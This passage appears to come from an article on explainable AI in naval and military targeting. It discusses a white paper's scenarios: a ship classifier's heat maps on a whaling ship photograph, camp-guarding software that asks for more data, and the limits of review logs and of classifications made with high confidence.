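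To show that the scenario is realistic, Anneken and colleagues ran a classifier on a photograph of a whaling ship. The two highest-scoring classes were "training ship", which they count as more or less civilian, at 28 percent, and "patrol boat" at 20 percent. Heat maps showed that the harpoon had raised the military score and the rigging had raised the civilian score. The researchers chose the photograph to illustrate the scenario and report no test with officers. The classifier had learned 20 classes from a database of fighting ships, and whaling ships were apparently not among them.

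The heat map helped because it directed the officer to a detail, which they verified by zooming in. A mine hunter who has only a label can't do that. On a slow link, the vehicle could still send the second label and its score, and the ship could store the text about the danger of each mistake.

Sometimes the operator needs more data instead of reasons. In another scenario from the white paper, software guarding a military camp detects a group of people but can't tell whether they are playing, running or digging. It reports that they are too far away, so the officer points a camera at them and sees children playing.

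The log in the submarine scenario would help investigators establish what the officer had seen. It would prove that the officer opened the analysis, but not that they understood it. The log could also make it easier to blame the officer for a mistake the display had encouraged.

The main weakness is that the software would not prompt for help when it misclassifies a target with high confidence. The duty to verify applies to every target, including those classified with high confidence. A navy could therefore require officers to open the analysis before any attack, whatever the confidence score.
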